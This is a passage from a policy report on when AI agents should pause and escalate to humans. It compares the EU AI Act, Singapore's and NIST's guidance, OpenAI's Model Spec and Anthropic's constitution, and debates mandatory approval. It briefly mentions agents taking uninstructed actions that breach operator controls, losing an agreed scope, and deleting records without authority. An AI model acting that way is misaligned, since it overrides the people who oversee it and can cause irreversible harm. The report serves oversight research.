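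A car waiting in an intersection is unsafe, so waiting for an answer by default was part of the problem. The cars needed a safer place to wait or an earlier order to pull over.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out for every car there, so fewer cars need to send requests. This addresses the common cause of the requests, but cars that cross more decisively also get fewer human checks. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised and said it now had a system for prioritising problems and had given hotline staff more training. It declined to disclose how many remote workers it has per car, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge it could now handle.

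California's regulators don't seem to have published a finding on the blackout. After gridlock involving Waymo cars on July 4, 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reported on proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. In November the state restricted Waymo's freeway operations, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* attributes the restriction to incidents on the freeways themselves.

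## What do laws, standards and developers' own rules require?

Most rules for AI agents require or recommend that a human be able to step in, but few specify how long the agent should wait for that human or what it should do if nobody responds. UN Regulation 157 specifies both for self-driving cars. There seems to be no comparable law for agents that work through software.

The table applies the five parts of an escalation rule to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026). Of these, only the AI Act is binding law, and Article 14 doesn't apply yet.

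| | Trigger | Hold | Reviewer | Deadline | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 (binding from December 2027) | Open | A person can halt the system in a safe state | Trained people with authority | Open | Open, except for biometric matches |
| Singapore's framework (voluntary) | Checkpoints that each organisation defines | The action waits for approval | Each organisation decides | Open | Open |
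| NIST's initiative (voluntary) | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| OpenAI's Model Spec (company policy) | Agreed limits, or a shutdown timer | The agent stops causing side effects | Usually the user | Open | After the timer expires, stay stopped |
| Anthropic's constitution (company policy) | A potentially destructive step | Pause that step and continue other work | A human with authority to approve | Open | Open |

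A company that followed all five would still have to choose its own deadline.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern systems it classes as high-risk. As adopted, Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

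An agent could comply with these provisions without ever asking a person anything, as long as someone can follow its work and stop it. In the terms used earlier, Article 14 requires a human on the loop and usually lets the designer decide whether to put one in the loop.

The exception is software that identifies people at a distance, such as from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so the action stays blocked if they don't respond. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

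The safe-state requirement matters for agents that change things as they work. A stop button that froze the billing agent while customers were active in both systems would halt it, but arguably not in a safe state. To meet the requirement, the provider would probably have to build in a fallback script like the one described earlier.

Article 14 also requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware that people tend to trust a machine's output too much. A warning and a training session might satisfy this, although awareness alone may not improve anyone's judgement. The article sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch and doesn't require anyone to measure how many they do.

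The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, weakened a related duty. Organisations originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff working with AI knew enough about it. They now have to support the development of that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The same regulation postponed Article 14. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 now applies from December 2, 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and education. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

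Even after those dates, many systems will be exempt. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new units of the unchanged system. A company that regularly replaces the language model inside its agent would probably struggle to claim this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

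The European Union has also moved machinery, which includes many industrial robots, out of the Act's main regime. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, and they must apply by August 2, 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where a sector's own law gives at least the same protection.

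Article 14 would probably never apply to the database agent, even though it could destroy a company's records. The Act classifies systems by their use, and deleting inactive customer records isn't on its list of high-risk uses. Screening job applicants is on the list, so Article 14 would apply to an agent that only ranks CVs.

### Voluntary guidance in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, wrote its framework specifically for AI agents. The country's digital minister announced it at Davos on January 22, 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

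Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's powers before deploying it and define checkpoints at which a human must approve an action. Irreversible actions are obvious candidates for checkpoints, so a company following this advice would probably require approval before the database agent deletes data. The company would still have to decide who gives that approval and how to handle requests made overnight.

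Singapore's IMDA updated the framework on May 20, 2026. The new version adds case studies of organisations using it and addresses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Companies can build the voluntary guidance into their procedures immediately, whereas Europe's binding rule is still a year away.

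US work on agent standards has mostly been about security and identity so far. In February 2026 NIST began an initiative with three parts: voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* presents the initiative as a way to build the confidence businesses need to adopt agents, but doesn't include a rule for when an agent must stop.

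The identity work could still help with one part of escalation. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, opened the subject for public comment. NIST was still developing it in late October, when Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a series on how agents prove who they are and what they may do. If the database agent carried a reliable record that it was acting for the sales manager, a gate could check whether the sales manager had any authority over finance's records. That would make the trigger more dependable and help the gate find the right reviewer, but it wouldn't ensure that the reviewer responded.

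NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is closer to a stopping rule. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting down undesired activity, and checking that containment works before the agent resumes. The document covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's controls. An agent that is only unsure whether it may delete a record has not caused such an incident, so the practices don't call for it to ask.

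### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version requires an agent to work within a scope of autonomy that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which subgoals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for clarification or approval. It must also include a shutdown timer or similar mechanism. When the time runs out, the agent has to end its work, stop causing side effects, and get explicit authorisation before continuing.

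This timer limits only how long the agent works. Suppose the sales manager gives the database agent three hours. If the time runs out after the manager has gone home, the agent stays stopped, so the rule fails closed. If the agent instead asks about finance's 300 records after one hour, the timer doesn't determine how long it should wait for a reply or whether it should do other work meanwhile. But the agent can't continue for more than another two hours without new permission.

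Developers and users cannot override the Model Spec's highest-ranking rules. If two of these rules conflict, the model should do nothing by default. Most of them are prohibitions, so inaction will usually satisfy both. Inaction is less suitable as a general default, as the earlier example of an intruder on a server showed.

OpenAI ranks instructions by source, with its own above the developer's and the developer's above the user's. If two instructions have the same rank, the later one wins. This works well when one person changes their mind, but less well when two people disagree. If the sales manager and the finance officer both write to the agent as users, the agent follows whoever wrote last, even though only one of them is responsible for the records. A developer can prevent this by stating in its own, higher-ranking instructions which department decides about which records.

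OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. It also says that ChatGPT drops part of a conversation that grows too long, and that the user may not know what the model can still see. The model could lose an agreed scope this way, much as apparently happened with Summer Yue's instruction to wait.

The company updated the Model Spec on August 18, 2026. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't mention agents' autonomy.

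### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic's constitution says more directly that waiting for a human can take a lot of time on a long task, and that Claude should look for ways to reduce the time lost, such as finding a way to put a question to someone, making its choices clear and reversible, and continuing useful work in the meantime. This is close to the advice that follows from the waiting models described earlier.

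Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be especially careful before a potentially destructive action, because mistakes can spread further when an agent acts autonomously. Pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. Anthropic doesn't quantify the drawbacks of pausing, so Claude has to estimate both the drawbacks and the benefits. Tests suggest that models may do this badly, because the agents seldom asked more often when the stakes were higher, but most of the models tested were small or old.

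Under another provision, if an AI agent without the authority to approve an action relays an approval, Claude should treat the message only as a report that someone approved, and should check consequential approvals against other information. Claude should also raise concerns before starting a task where possible, rather than abandon it halfway.

The two companies differ in how much they leave to the model's judgement. Anthropic generally prefers to explain its reasons and let Claude weigh them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company wants its models to follow a chain of command rather than pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own. OpenAI's approach is clearer about when an agent should stop and escalate, while Anthropic's gives more guidance on whether a particular interruption is worthwhile. Either company can change its document at any time, and neither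 document can block an action by a model that ignores it.

### The dispute over mandatory human approval

Supporters of mandatory approval argue that a person has to answer for a decision that seriously affects someone else. If a named officer approves a loan refusal, the applicant knows whom to challenge and a regulator knows whom to question. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which Britain's financial regulator warns that delegating work to agents could make it hard to identify anyone responsible for the outcome.

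A second argument is contestability, which EU data protection law has recognised since 2018. The law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In many cases where it allows them, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that an automated credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A lender may therefore still fall under the rule even if an employee signs off each score.

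But a right to contest a decision doesn't require approval beforehand. A bank can reverse a wrongly refused loan after an appeal, while a company can't restore a record after deleting the only copy. The right to contest decisions therefore supports advance approval mainly for actions that nobody can undo.

The best-known case against relying on human oversight is a 2022 article by Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms. Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found that the policies assume abilities people mostly lack. Green argued that the policies make flawed systems look safe, which can legitimise systems that governments should not use at all, and that they let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for errors to the front-line workers who were supposed to catch them.

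The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had called this shift a "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A human operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples was Air France flight 447, where public attention focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

A person supervising an automated system can be held criminally liable for an accident even when the company was also at fault. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had relied on the driver's sustained attention as its last safeguard. US accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about automation complacency.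 Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

A person reviewing an AI agent's actions may also lack the information needed to take responsibility for them. Reed and colleagues draw on earlier legal work which holds that accountability requires knowledge and control at the same time. A model's developer knows some of its weaknesses but not how each customer will use it. The company that builds the model into a product may know less about those weaknesses, and the customer may know even less. For example, a finance officer who approves a deletion may know the records well but not know that the model tends to confuse customers with similar names.

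The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew and could have prevented, with the organisation using the agent still primarily responsible. Microsoft funds the project behind the paper, but the proposal does little to favour Microsoft, because it would extend regulation to AI developers.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argued in 2023 that lawmakers often add a human to an automated process without deciding what that person is for. Someone who is there to catch errors needs time, information and practice, while someone who hears appeals needs the power to reverse decisions. If the only purpose is to have somebody to hold liable, the law can make the company liable instead of the reviewer.

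The scale of deployment strengthens the critics' case. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that businesses will soon run thousands of agents. Requiring people to approve everything those agents do would cause the overloaded queues and careless approvals described earlier. This is a good reason not to require approval for every action, but a weaker reason not to require it for a few irreversible ones, where reviewers can have enough time and the authority to refuse.

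Under Green's alternative, a government agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the plan and reject it. For an agent that asks for approval, the evidence could include how many planted errors its reviewers catch at their normal workload, a figure that Article 14 doesn't require anyone to collect.
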